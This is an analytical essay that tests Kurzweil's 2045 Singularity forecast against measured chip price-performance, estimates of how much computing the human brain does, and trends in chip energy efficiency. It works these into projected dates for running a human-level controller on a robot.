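Kurzweil has kept both dates. According to the publisher's description of his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and the Singularity will arrive by 2045. The description presents the Singularity as people connecting their brains directly to AI and becoming a million times more intelligent. Kurzweil's 2005 calculation gave the same year but was based on the output of computer factories.

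### The curve against measured prices

In Kurzweil's more optimistic forecast, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2020. For $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ by 2045, price-performance would have to rise ten-billion-fold in 25 years, which is 33 doublings, or one every nine months.

Measured progress is much slower. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, divided the combined computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the money spent on them. Performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year after inflation, a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's newest generation of chips.

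Three years is short for measuring a trend, but a nine-year comparison gives much the same rate. Epoch AI finds that NVIDIA's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016. That is also an improvement of about 49% a year.

Kurzweil's own experience suggests slower progress than he forecast. He compared a computer he used as a student in 1967 with one he owned in 2004 and found that a dollar bought twice as much speed every 18.5 months. At that rate, a ten-billion-fold gain takes about 50 years, double the time he allowed. He argued that better memory and software made the true doubling time shorter.

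Computing power per dollar is also lower than Kurzweil expected. To compare chips that work at different precisions, Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. By the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 1.4 × 10¹² of these bit-operations per second, so $1,000 bought about 9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, or 3.5 × 10¹⁴ at 4-bit. Kurzweil's more cautious projection for 2025, 10¹⁶, was about 110 times the 16-bit figure and 29 times the 4-bit one. Adjusting for inflation since 2005 would raise the measured figures by about two thirds and narrow the gap. But a complete computer costs more than its chip and rarely runs at its peak speed, which widens the gap.

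Moravec and Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy a brain-equivalent computer at about the same time. Moravec's forecast came closer because he thought a brain needed 10¹⁴ operations per second, a hundredth of Kurzweil's estimate. That is close to what $1,000 now buys at 16-bit precision.

Starting from the 16-bit figure for the end of 2025, different doubling times give these dates:

| Doubling time | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for $1,000 | 10²⁶ FLOP/s for $1,000 |
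|---|---|---|
| 9 months (what Kurzweil needed) | 2031 | 2056 |
| 1.4 years (fast end of Epoch's range) | 2035 | 2082 |
| 1.7 years (Epoch's central estimate) | 2037 | 2094 |
| 2.3 years (slow end of Epoch's range) | 2041 | 2118 |

At 4-bit precision, each date would come two doublings earlier. On these trends, the computing that Kurzweil assigned to one brain becomes affordable between about 2035 and 2041, so his estimate and current price trends can produce a forecast of roughly 2040. That would still be a forecast about price. The computing behind his 2045 date would arrive near the end of the century, if chips could keep improving for that long.

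The world's total computing power has grown much faster than price-performance, mostly because buyers have spent more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Buyers spent about $60 billion on these chips in the last quarter of 2025, or $240 billion at an annual rate. A year of sales at that level adds about 2 × 10²² FLOP/s at 16 bits, roughly a five-thousandth of Kurzweil's figure for all human brains.

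If sales of computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would reach Kurzweil's figure for all human brains around 2035, only a few years after the early 2030s date he predicted. But with computing power per dollar rising 49% a year, buyers would have to spend about $28 trillion on chips that year, roughly a quarter of current world economic output. If annual spending stopped growing at the $1 trillion Kurzweil assumed, sales would not reach his figure until around 2043.

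Slower growth also makes the forecast date depend more on the estimate of the brain's computing. Kurzweil argued that this estimate hardly affected his forecast, because growth was so fast that an estimate 1,000 times too low would delay the Singularity by only about eight years. With a doubling time of 1.7 years, the same error would delay it by 17 years, and an estimate a million times too low would delay it by 34 years instead of the 15 he expected.

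### The law of accelerating returns and its critics

Kurzweil calls the tendency of technology to speed up its own progress the law of accelerating returns. He gives a simple mathematical model of it. Let V be the computing power that a unit of money buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that better knowledge makes better computers, and that better computers help people to gain knowledge faster:

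V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W

Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to its current amount, which gives exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. To make the doubling time shrink, Kurzweil assumes that the resources devoted to computing, N, also grow exponentially. The rate of progress becomes c₂NV, and knowledge grows as an exponential of an exponential.

The weak point is Kurzweil's assumption that c₂, the amount of new knowledge that a given amount of computing produces, is constant. If discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, c₂ falls, and the doubling time can stay the same or lengthen even while investment grows. This would fit the record since 2023, in which spending on AI chips rose steeply but price-performance doubled less often than once a year, the rate he reported in 2005.

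Kurzweil answers the common objection that exponential growth always runs into limits by arguing that a new technology takes over whenever an old one slows down. He agrees that individual technologies reach limits, and compares them to rabbits introduced to Australia, whose numbers exploded until they reached what the land could support. But computing moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and then integrated circuits, and exponential growth continued through every change. This is evidence that one technology's limits need not end the trend. However, the next change is late. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional molecular computing to take over when conventional chips reached their limits, before 2020, but AI chips are still silicon integrated circuits.

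Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, made a different criticism in his essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argued that an exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, so people at any point on it see a gentle slope behind them and a steep climb ahead. Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that the Singularity is a metaphor taken from black holes. It refers to the event horizon, the boundary past which an outside observer can hardly see, and requires no infinite quantity. This answers the complaint that real growth never becomes infinite, but it does not answer Kelly's point as it applies to the date. How far ahead people can see is a matter of judgement, so 2045 cannot be derived from the curve alone.

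In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized the software side of Kurzweil's forecast, arguing that faster chips would not be enough. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs either a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or a method for creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought neuroscience had barely begun to explain the brain and would have to speed up enormously to finish by 2045.

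In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the book and had ignored its arguments. In the book, he accepts that hardware alone is insufficient, but argues that knowledge of the brain also grows exponentially and that researchers quickly turn new data into working models. He adds that the brain's design cannot be hopelessly complex, because the compressed human genome takes up only 30 to 100 million bytes. An adult brain contains far more information than that, which comes from growth and learning.

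A short genome does limit how much design information there is to find, but it is little help in estimating how long people will take to understand what the genes build. AI advanced mainly through systems built from scratch, as engineers trained large neural networks on text and images without first working out how the brain does the same tasks. This weakens Allen's case, since much of the progress did not depend on advances in neuroscience. It also weakens Kurzweil's explanation of why the software would arrive by 2029, even if the date turns out to be about right.

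In 2010 Kurzweil rated 86% of his own predictions as accurate, but *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates are much lower.

### The 2045 Initiative

In February 2011 Dmitry Itskov, a wealthy Russian entrepreneur, founded the 2045 Initiative, which aimed to make people immortal by moving their minds into artificial bodies. ABC News' *Human Immortality in 33 Years Claims Dmitry Itskov's 2045 Initiative* (2012) reports that dozens of scientists had joined him. It is unclear whether Itskov took the year from Kurzweil. Singularity Weblog's interview *Dmitry Itskov* reports that Itskov had not heard of the singularity at first.

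Itskov's project had four stages, each with a different kind of body, or "avatar":

| Stage | Goal | Target date | What controls the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A robot that a person operates remotely by thought | 2020 | The person's brain, elsewhere |
| B | A robot containing a transplanted human brain | 2025 | The transplanted brain |
| C | A robot with an artificial brain that holds a person's mind | 2035 | A computer |
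| D | A mind with a hologram-like body | 2045 | Unspecified |

Itskov set these dates as goals for a research programme. Fortune's *How would you like to invest in immortality* (2013) reports that he compared it to the American space programme, whose achievements would have looked impossible in 1939, thirty years before the moon landing. The comparison is a reason to be ambitious, but it can't be used to calculate when an artificial brain could fit into a robot.

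Itskov presented the plan at the Global Future 2045 congress in New York in June 2013. UPI (2013) reported that prototypes of remotely controlled robots already existed and that he expected an operator to feel some sensation through one by 2020. An attendee wrote in Robohub's *Dreaming of robot avitars* that the organisers seemed to stall so that they could unveil the "Itskov Head", a robotic likeness of the founder, but it never appeared. The attendee was more impressed by the scientists who described their current work.

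The target dates for the first two stages have passed. People can control some robots through brain signals, and could do so in simpler forms before the congress, but no surgeon has transplanted a human brain into a robot. Neither stage would have required a computer as capable as a brain, because a human brain would have controlled the robot in both.

Stage C would require one, and it is the only part of the plan that clearly bears on fitting a human-level controller into a body. Its computer would have to reproduce a particular person, which is more demanding than controlling a general-purpose robot. On Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a robot with 100 W for computing would need 10¹⁷ calculations per second per watt, more than a million times the 64-bit efficiency of the supercomputer Frontier.

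## How much computing a human brain does: estimates from 2008 to 2023

Forecasts based on the brain estimate how much computing it does, then count the doublings chips need to match it. The date therefore depends as much on the brain estimate as on the trend in chips. A tenfold higher estimate requires log₂ 10, or about 3.3, more doublings, which delays the date by 6.6 years if chips double their energy efficiency every two years. At that rate, the hundredfold gap between Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second and Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ changes the date by about 13 years.

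Estimates published since 2008 run from 10¹³ to 10⁴³ FLOP/s. Researchers broadly agree on how many neurons a brain has. Most of the spread comes from disagreement about how much of the activity inside and between neurons a computer would have to reproduce.

### Copying a brain in software

The highest figures are for emulation, which means copying a brain in software so closely that the copy behaves like the original. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, estimated the cost in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). It depends on the level of detail. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, quotes these figures from the roadmap:

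| What the program simulates | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Groups of neurons, as continuous signals | 10¹⁵ |
| A network of individual neurons that fire (a "spiking neural network") | 10¹⁸ |
| The chemicals that take part in each cell's metabolism (the "metabolome") | 10²⁵ |
| The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

The consensus in an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on emulation was that the level of detail needed lay between the spiking network and the metabolome. The computing estimates for those two levels differ by seven powers of ten, or 23 doublings, which would take 46 years at two years each. Carlsmith notes that the workshop's attendees were not a random sample, and the estimates are rough. He also points out that the estimate for the spiking network does not follow from the method used for the others. With 10¹⁵ components, ten operations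 each and 1,000 time steps a second, it should be 10¹⁹ operations a second.

Sandberg later argued, in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, that the energy needed to emulate a brain is a poor guide to the energy needed for AI. An emulation has to compute billions of neural firings because it copies them. An AI designed from scratch could work directly with higher-level representations, such as the objects in a scene and their positions, and its energy use would depend on how many of these it processes. The two would need similar amounts of energy only if the human way of thinking were the most efficient one or the easiest to build.

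Chess is an example of how large the difference can be. According to Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, a neural network with under 50 million parameters can play better than any person, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. But if Moravec's paradox holds, engineers will find it harder to reduce the computing needed for seeing and moving than for chess.

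### Counting the brain's signals

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, to do any cognitive task a brain can do. For tasks that also need a body, he counted only the brain's part. He compared the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. Studying the steel bridge can show that a certain number of bricks would be enough, but it does not give the smallest number needed, and the question of how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to has no clear answer.

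He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The one he trusts most counts the signals between neurons. A neuron sends a spike, a brief electrical pulse, which passes through synapses to other neurons:

10¹¹ neurons × 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each = 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses

× 0.1 to 1 spikes a second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second

× 1 to 100 operations per signal = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

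Carlsmith uses a lower firing rate than many older estimates, some of which assumed 100 spikes a second. Neurons can fire that fast, but the brain could not supply the energy for all of them to do it. Carlsmith relies on the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who calculated from energy use that neurons in the cortex average about 0.16 spikes a second. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells, which may explain why rates are higher in some recordings.

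One operation per signal, a single addition, is enough if a spike's only relevant effect is to raise or lower the next neuron's voltage by a fixed amount (the strength of the synapse). Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit precision would be adequate, because most estimates of the information in a synapse's strength are around five bits or lower. On many chips, this makes the requirement easier to meet than if it called for the same number of 16-bit operations.

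The upper figure of 100 operations allows for effects that a single addition leaves out. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allotted 40 operations to the voltage change, which builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds. The other 60 are a margin for mechanisms that nobody understands well yet.

A program also has to work out when each neuron fires. Synapses outnumber neurons at least a thousandfold, so this might seem a small extra cost. But a neuron fires less than once a second on average, and a simulation may have to check a thousand times a second whether it is about to. The cost depends on the model of the neuron:

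| Model of a neuron | Operations per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of an artificial neural network | 1 every 10 ms | 10¹³ |
| Simplified spiking neuron | 13 every 1 ms | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions | 120 every 0.1 ms | about 10¹⁷ |
| Deep network that imitates one cortical neuron | 10 million every 1 ms | about 10²¹ |

Carlsmith again settles on 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. He thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more detailed than necessary, because simpler models have predicted the firing of real neurons fairly well.

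The last row of the table is the main evidence for a much higher figure. In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a seven-layer network to predict the output of a single cortical neuron to the millisecond. If imitating a neuron takes a deep network, its dendrites, the branches that receive signals, may do a lot of computing of their own. However, the network was imitating a detailed computer model of a neuron that received random signals, and it is uncertain how accurate such models are. Doing the neuron's job may also take less computing than the network uses. Carlsmith found little other evidence that dendrites increase the brain's computing so much.

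In the most common way of training a neural network, the learning step takes about as much computing as running the network, so learning only roughly doubles the total. Lennie's energy figures suggest a similar limit for the brain, because ordinary signalling takes more than half of the cortex's energy, leaving less than half for learning and everything else. A robot trained in advance could do without most of the computing needed for learning.

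Nobody has tested this way of counting on a whole animal. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but no simulation behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations. At Carlsmith's rates, simulating the worm's 7,000 connections would take fewer than a million operations a second, so a lack of computing power can't be the reason. Until a simulation succeeds, it is uncertain whether one operation per signal, or even 100, captures everything that matters.

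### Checks from function, physics and communication

The functional method scales up from the retina, as Moravec did. Carlsmith gives it less weight, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. The result also depends heavily on the program used to model the retina. Recent neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells take at least 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell, and about a million such cells send signals down the optic nerve. That makes 10¹³ FLOP/s for the retina, ten thousand times Moravec's figure, and his scaling would give 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the brain. These networks were built for accuracy, so they may use far more computing than the retina's job requires. Eric Drexler, a technology researcher, started instead from programs that recognise images, recognise speech and translate text. He concluded in 2019 that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough for a whole brain.

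Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, which limits how fast a brain running on 20 W can compute, just as it limits Kurzweil's 2045 computer. Sandberg put the brain's limit at 1.6 × 10²² irreversible operations a second. He used 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, and the more usual figure of 3 × 10⁻²¹ lowers the limit to about 7 × 10²¹. A floating-point operation on ordinary hardware erases several bits or more, so the limit is around 10²¹ FLOP/s at most. Levy and Calvert calculated that the cortex uses far more energy for communication than for computation, so the brain probably computes far more slowly than this limit allows.

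The fourth method compares communication. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses traversed edges per second, which counts how often signals cross connections in a network. AI Impacts argues that operations per second may be the wrong measure because moving data often takes more resources than processing it. It estimates that signals in the brain cross 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ connections a second. The few supercomputers with both figures available had about 1.7 billion crossings a second for every trillion FLOP/s. A computer with the same ratio and as much communication as the brain would therefore have about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

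This count of signals is close to Carlsmith's, but the result is higher because the supercomputers' ratio implies nearly 600 operations per signal, while he allows 1 to 100. That ratio reflects how engineers built those machines, and a computer with faster links between its parts would need fewer FLOP/s to match the brain. Carlsmith included the method mainly to encourage further work and did not check the estimates.

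Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and he puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%. He stresses that he is a philosopher by training and that neuroscientists have no consensus. The experts who agreed to talk to him may also have favoured low figures. His range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ spans just over 13 doublings, or almost 27 years at two years each. The estimate also assumes that the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it needs. In 2020, a chip that cost about $10,000 could do 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so ten of them could reach the middle of his range if they were kept supplied with data.

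### Byrnes and Cannell on what a single chip can run

In January 2023 Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, estimated a 75% chance that a gaming PC with a single NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AI that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. His estimate assumes that people have known how to build such an AI for about three years and have had time to make it efficient.

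His calculation starts from Carlsmith's but uses lower figures in three places. He puts the number of signals at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ a second, because most neurons have fewer synapses than the large cortical cells behind the higher counts, and because the evidence favours a firing rate near 0.1 per second. He then allows one operation per signal. In one theory of cortical neurons that he finds plausible, dendrites mostly combine signals with simple AND and OR steps, which would take much less computing than one floating-point operation.

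Finally, he divides his estimate by perhaps 100 because an engineer who understands what the brain's circuits do can program those functions directly, without simulating the circuits. For example, a laptop can multiply two numbers in a few clock cycles, but simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication would take it orders of magnitude longer.

With all three steps, the brain's work comes to between 10¹¹ and 10¹² FLOP/s, so Byrnes calls 10¹⁴ a very conservative upper bound. The RTX 4090 does 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at 32-bit precision. But it is rated at 450 W, so even if Byrnes is right, the card would exceed a humanoid's 100 W budget.

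Byrnes admits that he offers the factor of 100 without justification. In December 2025 he added an example that gives a similar number. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 MHz. Ordinary 25 MHz computers could imitate it well enough to play its games, but a programmer who wanted a perfect imitation struggled to run it at full speed on a 3 GHz machine, which is 120 times as fast as 25 MHz. The programmers who wrote the less exact imitations knew what the console was supposed to do, but nobody knows this for most of the brain. If engineers never find out, the hundredfold reduction disappears. The bound of 10¹⁴ would still hold as long as Byrnes is right about the signals and the amount of computing each one takes.

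Others disagree about how much computing is needed. David Dalrymple, a computer scientist whom Carlsmith also consulted, argued for about 1,000 operations per synapse per second, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for 10¹⁴ synapses. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median of 108 forecasts was that an AI that matches people would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after the first such AI is demonstrated.

Jacob Cannell, who had commented on a draft of the essay, also arrives at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but for a different reason. He accepts that about 10¹⁴ signals cross the brain's synapses every second, and argues that a graphics chip can't process them at its rated speed. The chip reaches that speed only when it multiplies dense matrices, which are tables of numbers with few zeros. A table of the brain's connections would be mostly zeros because each neuron connects to a small fraction of the others, so the chip would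 spend most of its time multiplying by zero. Cannell estimates that even within a small patch of cortex, at least nine out of ten possible connections are missing. The 10¹⁴ synapses therefore need a table of 10¹⁵ entries, and updating it 100 times a second takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

He thinks memory bandwidth would be the limit before that. A simulation of one brain uses each connection once per step and then has to fetch the next, so it needs about one byte from memory for every operation. At 10¹⁴ signals a second, that is 10¹⁴ bytes a second, and an RTX 4090 reads 10¹². By this calculation, simulating one brain would take 100 cards even if the program skips every zero.

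Storing the connections would take even more cards, about 4,000, because 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each occupy 100 TB and each card holds 24 GB. In an earlier essay, *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell concluded that a single graphics chip from 2021 has enough computing for a brain-sized circuit but less than a thousandth of the memory. Holding the circuit would take about 1,000 chips, which could then run 1,000 copies of it at once. That may suit a data centre, where a thousand AIs can share one set of stored connections, but a robot would have to carry all that memory for a single mind.

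Byrnes replies that the brain's stored knowledge would take up much less space than the number of synapses implies. He reasons that about a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge found in a language model. He guesses that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would compress to 100 GB and still contain 100 times as much of this knowledge as a person does. A tenth of the cortex would then hold 1 GB and the whole cortex 10 GB, which an RTX 4090 can read 100 times a second. He also thinks that most of a person's memory is dormant at any moment. His example is someone who fails to connect a painting with an old drawing until a friend gives a hint. If the brain searched all its memories several times a second, the person wouldn't need the hint.

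In June 2024, Byrnes raised his upper limit from 10 GB to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes says the change hardly affects his conclusion, because he had allowed for errors of that size. But it matters for a robot's computer, because 100 GB of knowledge would no longer fit on the card he chose, and a machine with the same bandwidth could read it only ten times a second.

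Cannell agrees that the brain probably contains far less than 100 TB of information, but he and Byrnes disagree about whether a machine can run on the compact version. Cannell argues that compact storage always requires extra computing. For example, a neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very little space, but looking up a single point then involves every parameter. A larger data structure, such as a tree, finds the point in a few steps. He thinks the brain uses the larger, faster kind of storage, and that compressing it to 10 GB would greatly increase the number of operations.

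Byrnes tests Cannell's argument with GPT-3. He estimates that running it forwards and backwards once takes 3 × 10¹¹ operations. If the brain does 10¹⁴ operations a second and a tenth of the cortex handles language, a 0.3-second thought takes 3 × 10¹². GPT-3, the compact model, would then need a tenth of the brain's operations, but by Cannell's argument it should need more. Cannell replies that GPT-3 takes 8 × 10¹¹ operations and the language areas take between 3 × 10¹¹ and 3 × 10¹², which makes them about equal. He adds that the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth of the text. The test is weak with either set of figures, because it assumes that one run of GPT-3 is equivalent to 0.3 seconds of human thought.

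Robot models are better evidence on this question. Most of the leading ones fit in 10 to 28 GB at 16-bit precision and can already handle many objects. This supports Byrnes's view that useful control needs far less than 100 TB. These models are still far less skilled than people, though, and matching human skill may take much more memory.

Byrnes and Cannell also disagree about the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement and contains about half of the brain's neurons or more. Byrnes leaves most of it out because he thinks it exists to compensate for slow nerve signals, a problem that chips don't have. Cannell thinks it would take even more computing to simulate than the cortex, because its connections are sparser. The disagreement may hardly matter for an AI that does science, but a robot has to coordinate its limbs. Although its wires are fast, its motors and joints respond with a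 delay that the controller has to predict.

Byrnes thinks the most likely way he could be wrong is that AI researchers miss an important principle the brain uses to save computing, and make up for it with bigger models. The first human-level controllers could then need much more computing than a brain does, whichever estimate of the brain's computing is correct.

### Biological anchors: from the brain to a training run

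Carlsmith's study also informed a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy. The report used "biological anchors" to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median estimate was about 2050.

Cotra assumed that such an AI would need roughly as many FLOP/s to run as a brain, and estimated how much computing it would take to train. Her lowest anchor is the computing that a brain does while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, this comes to 10²⁴ operations. Her highest is all the computing done by animals' nervous systems over evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most weight to anchors in between, which she extrapolated from the amount of training that neural networks of different sizes need. To get a date, she projected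 how fast chips would get cheaper, how fast algorithms would improve and how much companies would be willing to spend on one training run.

Estimates of the computing needed for training are even more uncertain than estimates of the computing a brain does. Byrnes notes that raising a person to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computing that the engineer's brain does in a year of work. For AI, he cites an estimate that the ratio of training to a year of work is several hundred million. The two ratios differ by a factor of about 10⁷, or 23 doublings. The anchor based on a single lifetime now looks too low, since companies have trained language models with more than 10²⁵ operations and none of them can control a body as well as a person.

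In 2022, Cotra brought her median forward to about 2040. Both dates are for a training run, which does not have to fit in a body. Suppose a company trains a human-level model in 2040, and running it takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 8-bit precision. A robot could use the model over a network that same year. To run it onboard with 100 W of power, the robot would need a chip that sustains 10¹³ FLOP/s per watt at that precision, and Cotra's calculation does not show when anyone will make one.

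## Chip energy efficiency, 2011 to 2026, and the calculation that gives a date in the 2040s

We can calculate that date from the trend in chips' energy efficiency. This trend differs from the price trend that Moravec and Kurzweil used, because a chip can become cheaper without drawing less power. Until about 2000, computers' energy efficiency doubled roughly every year and a half. It has improved more slowly since then, and recent estimates of the doubling time range from about two to three years, a difference large enough to move a forecast by almost a decade.

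### Koomey's law and its slowdown

In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (2011), Koomey, Berard and colleagues traced the energy efficiency of electronic computers from ENIAC in 1946 to the machines of 2009. For each machine, they divided the number of calculations it could do in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour. The result doubled every 1.57 years, a trend engineers now call Koomey's law.

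Before the microchip, when most computers used vacuum tubes, energy efficiency doubled every 1.35 years between 1946 and 1958. Among personal computers, it doubled every 1.52 years from 1975 on. In both periods, designers had to save power to make faster machines, because heat made tubes unreliable and a chip packed with smaller transistors would overheat unless each transistor used less power.

The trend matters most for machines that carry their own power. Batteries improved much more slowly than chips, so laptops and phones became practical mainly because a given calculation took less energy each year. At that pace, a robot controller that needs 1,000 W would need 100 W five years later. Koomey and colleagues expected the improvements to continue.

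Efficiency gains had already slowed. Koomey (2015), in *Our article, “Efficiency's brief reprieve”*, reported that efficiency at peak output had doubled only every 2.7 years since 2000. The earlier study probably missed the change because it fitted one line to 63 years of data, and recent machines from the same year differed in efficiency by a factor of two or three. AI Impacts' *Electrical efficiency of computing* puts the slower doubling time at 2.5 years and notes no obvious controversy about it. Doubling every 2.5 years gives a 16-fold improvement in a decade, compared with 100-fold for doubling every 1.5 years, according to an article in Electronic Design.

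Wires are probably part of the reason. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) explains that a smaller transistor takes less energy to switch, but a thinner wire takes almost as much energy per unit of length to charge as a thicker one. A modern chip contains kilometres of wire, and charging it now probably uses more energy than switching the transistors.

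Laptop owners didn't notice the slowdown because laptops run at their peak only 1 or 2% of the time, so manufacturers could save energy by switching off idle parts. According to the article in Electronic Design, the efficiency of AMD's laptop chips in typical use doubled every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016. A working robot gains much less from switching off idle parts because it has to keep seeing, planning and balancing for as long as it moves, so a forecast for robots should use efficiency at peak output.

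### The rate for AI chips

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gave a doubling time of 3.0 years for the energy efficiency of graphics chips used for machine learning. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) gave two years for the leading chips.

The newest figure is harder to use because its source gives two conflicting rates. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) says that leading chips become about 40% more efficient each year and that their efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years. But efficiency growing 40% a year would double in just over two years, and a doubling time of 2.7 years means growth of 29% a year. It also says that NVIDIA's B200, from 2024, does roughly three times as much computing per watt as the A100, from 2020, which implies a doubling time of about 2.5 years.

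Comparing individual chips shows where the fast and slow figures come from. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) lists the energy that NVIDIA's data-centre chips use for a trillion operations at 16-bit precision:

| Chip | Year | Joules per trillion operations |
|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 14.14 |
| A100 | 2020 | 1.28 |
| B200 | 2024 | 0.44 |

Efficiency rose 11-fold in the first four years and 2.9-fold in the next four, so the doubling time lengthened from about 1.2 years to 2.6. Some of the early gain was a one-time improvement from tensor cores, circuits built to multiply matrices, which NVIDIA introduced after the P100. An average over the whole period therefore overstates the recent rate of progress.

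Chips also became more efficient by using lower-precision numbers. Energy per operation fell by 42% a year at each chip's lowest precision, compared with 31% a year at 16 bits. But AI chips already use 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, and Epoch AI thinks there is little or no room to go lower.

Figures for NVIDIA's 2026 Rubin generation are available only second-hand. The gu-log blog post *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026) relays a SemiAnalysis estimate that 8-bit computing per watt improved by about 47% from Hopper, the 2022 generation, to Blackwell, and by nearly 83% from Blackwell to Rubin. Together, these gains amount to a 2.7-fold improvement in four years, or a doubling every 2.8 years, though the post presents them as acceleration.

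Whole supercomputers have improved at a similar pace. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance per watt of AI supercomputers grew 1.34-fold a year, almost entirely because of better chips. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the top machine in the general ranking of supercomputers by efficiency went from 4.5 billion FLOP/s per watt in late 2013 to 65.39 billion in 2023, with no significant improvement in the last lists it covered.

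| Measured by | Machines | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koomey and colleagues | Computers of all kinds | 1946–2009 | 1.6 years |
| Koomey | Computers at peak output | after 2000 | 2.7 years |
| *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* | Most efficient supercomputer | 2013–2023 | 2.6 years |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | AI supercomputers | to 2025 | 2.4 years |
| Epoch AI | Machine-learning graphics chips | to 2023 | 3.0 years |
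| Rahman | Leading AI chips | to 2024 | 2.0 years |
| *To Store or To Regenerate?* | NVIDIA chips, 16-bit | 2020–2024 | 2.6 years |
| gu-log | NVIDIA chips, 8-bit | 2022–2026 | 2.8 years |

Some of these doubling times were calculated from growth rates or from the first and last values. Two years is the optimistic end of the range for recent chips, and the doubling time for the newest ones is closer to three.

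### From a trend to a date

Four numbers are enough to turn the trend into a date:

date = start year + doubling time × log₂ (required FLOP/s ÷ watts ÷ starting efficiency)

NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper chip from 2022, does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision on 700 W, or 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt. If a human-level controller needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and the robot can supply 100 W, the chip must do 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per watt, 714 times as much as the H100. That is 9.5 doublings. If efficiency doubles every two years, they take 19 years from 2022, which gives a date of 2041.

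The table applies the same arithmetic to the range of brain estimates from the previous section. None of the dates is a published forecast.

| Computing needed | Power | Gain needed over the H100 | Date, doubling every 2 years | Date, doubling every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 100 W | none | 2022 | 2022 |
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 20 W | 3.6-fold | 2026 | 2028 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 100 W | 7-fold | 2028 | 2031 |
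| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 20 W | 36-fold | 2032 | 2037 |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 100 W | 71-fold | 2034 | 2040 |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 20 W | 357-fold | 2039 | 2047 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 100 W | 714-fold | 2041 | 2050 |
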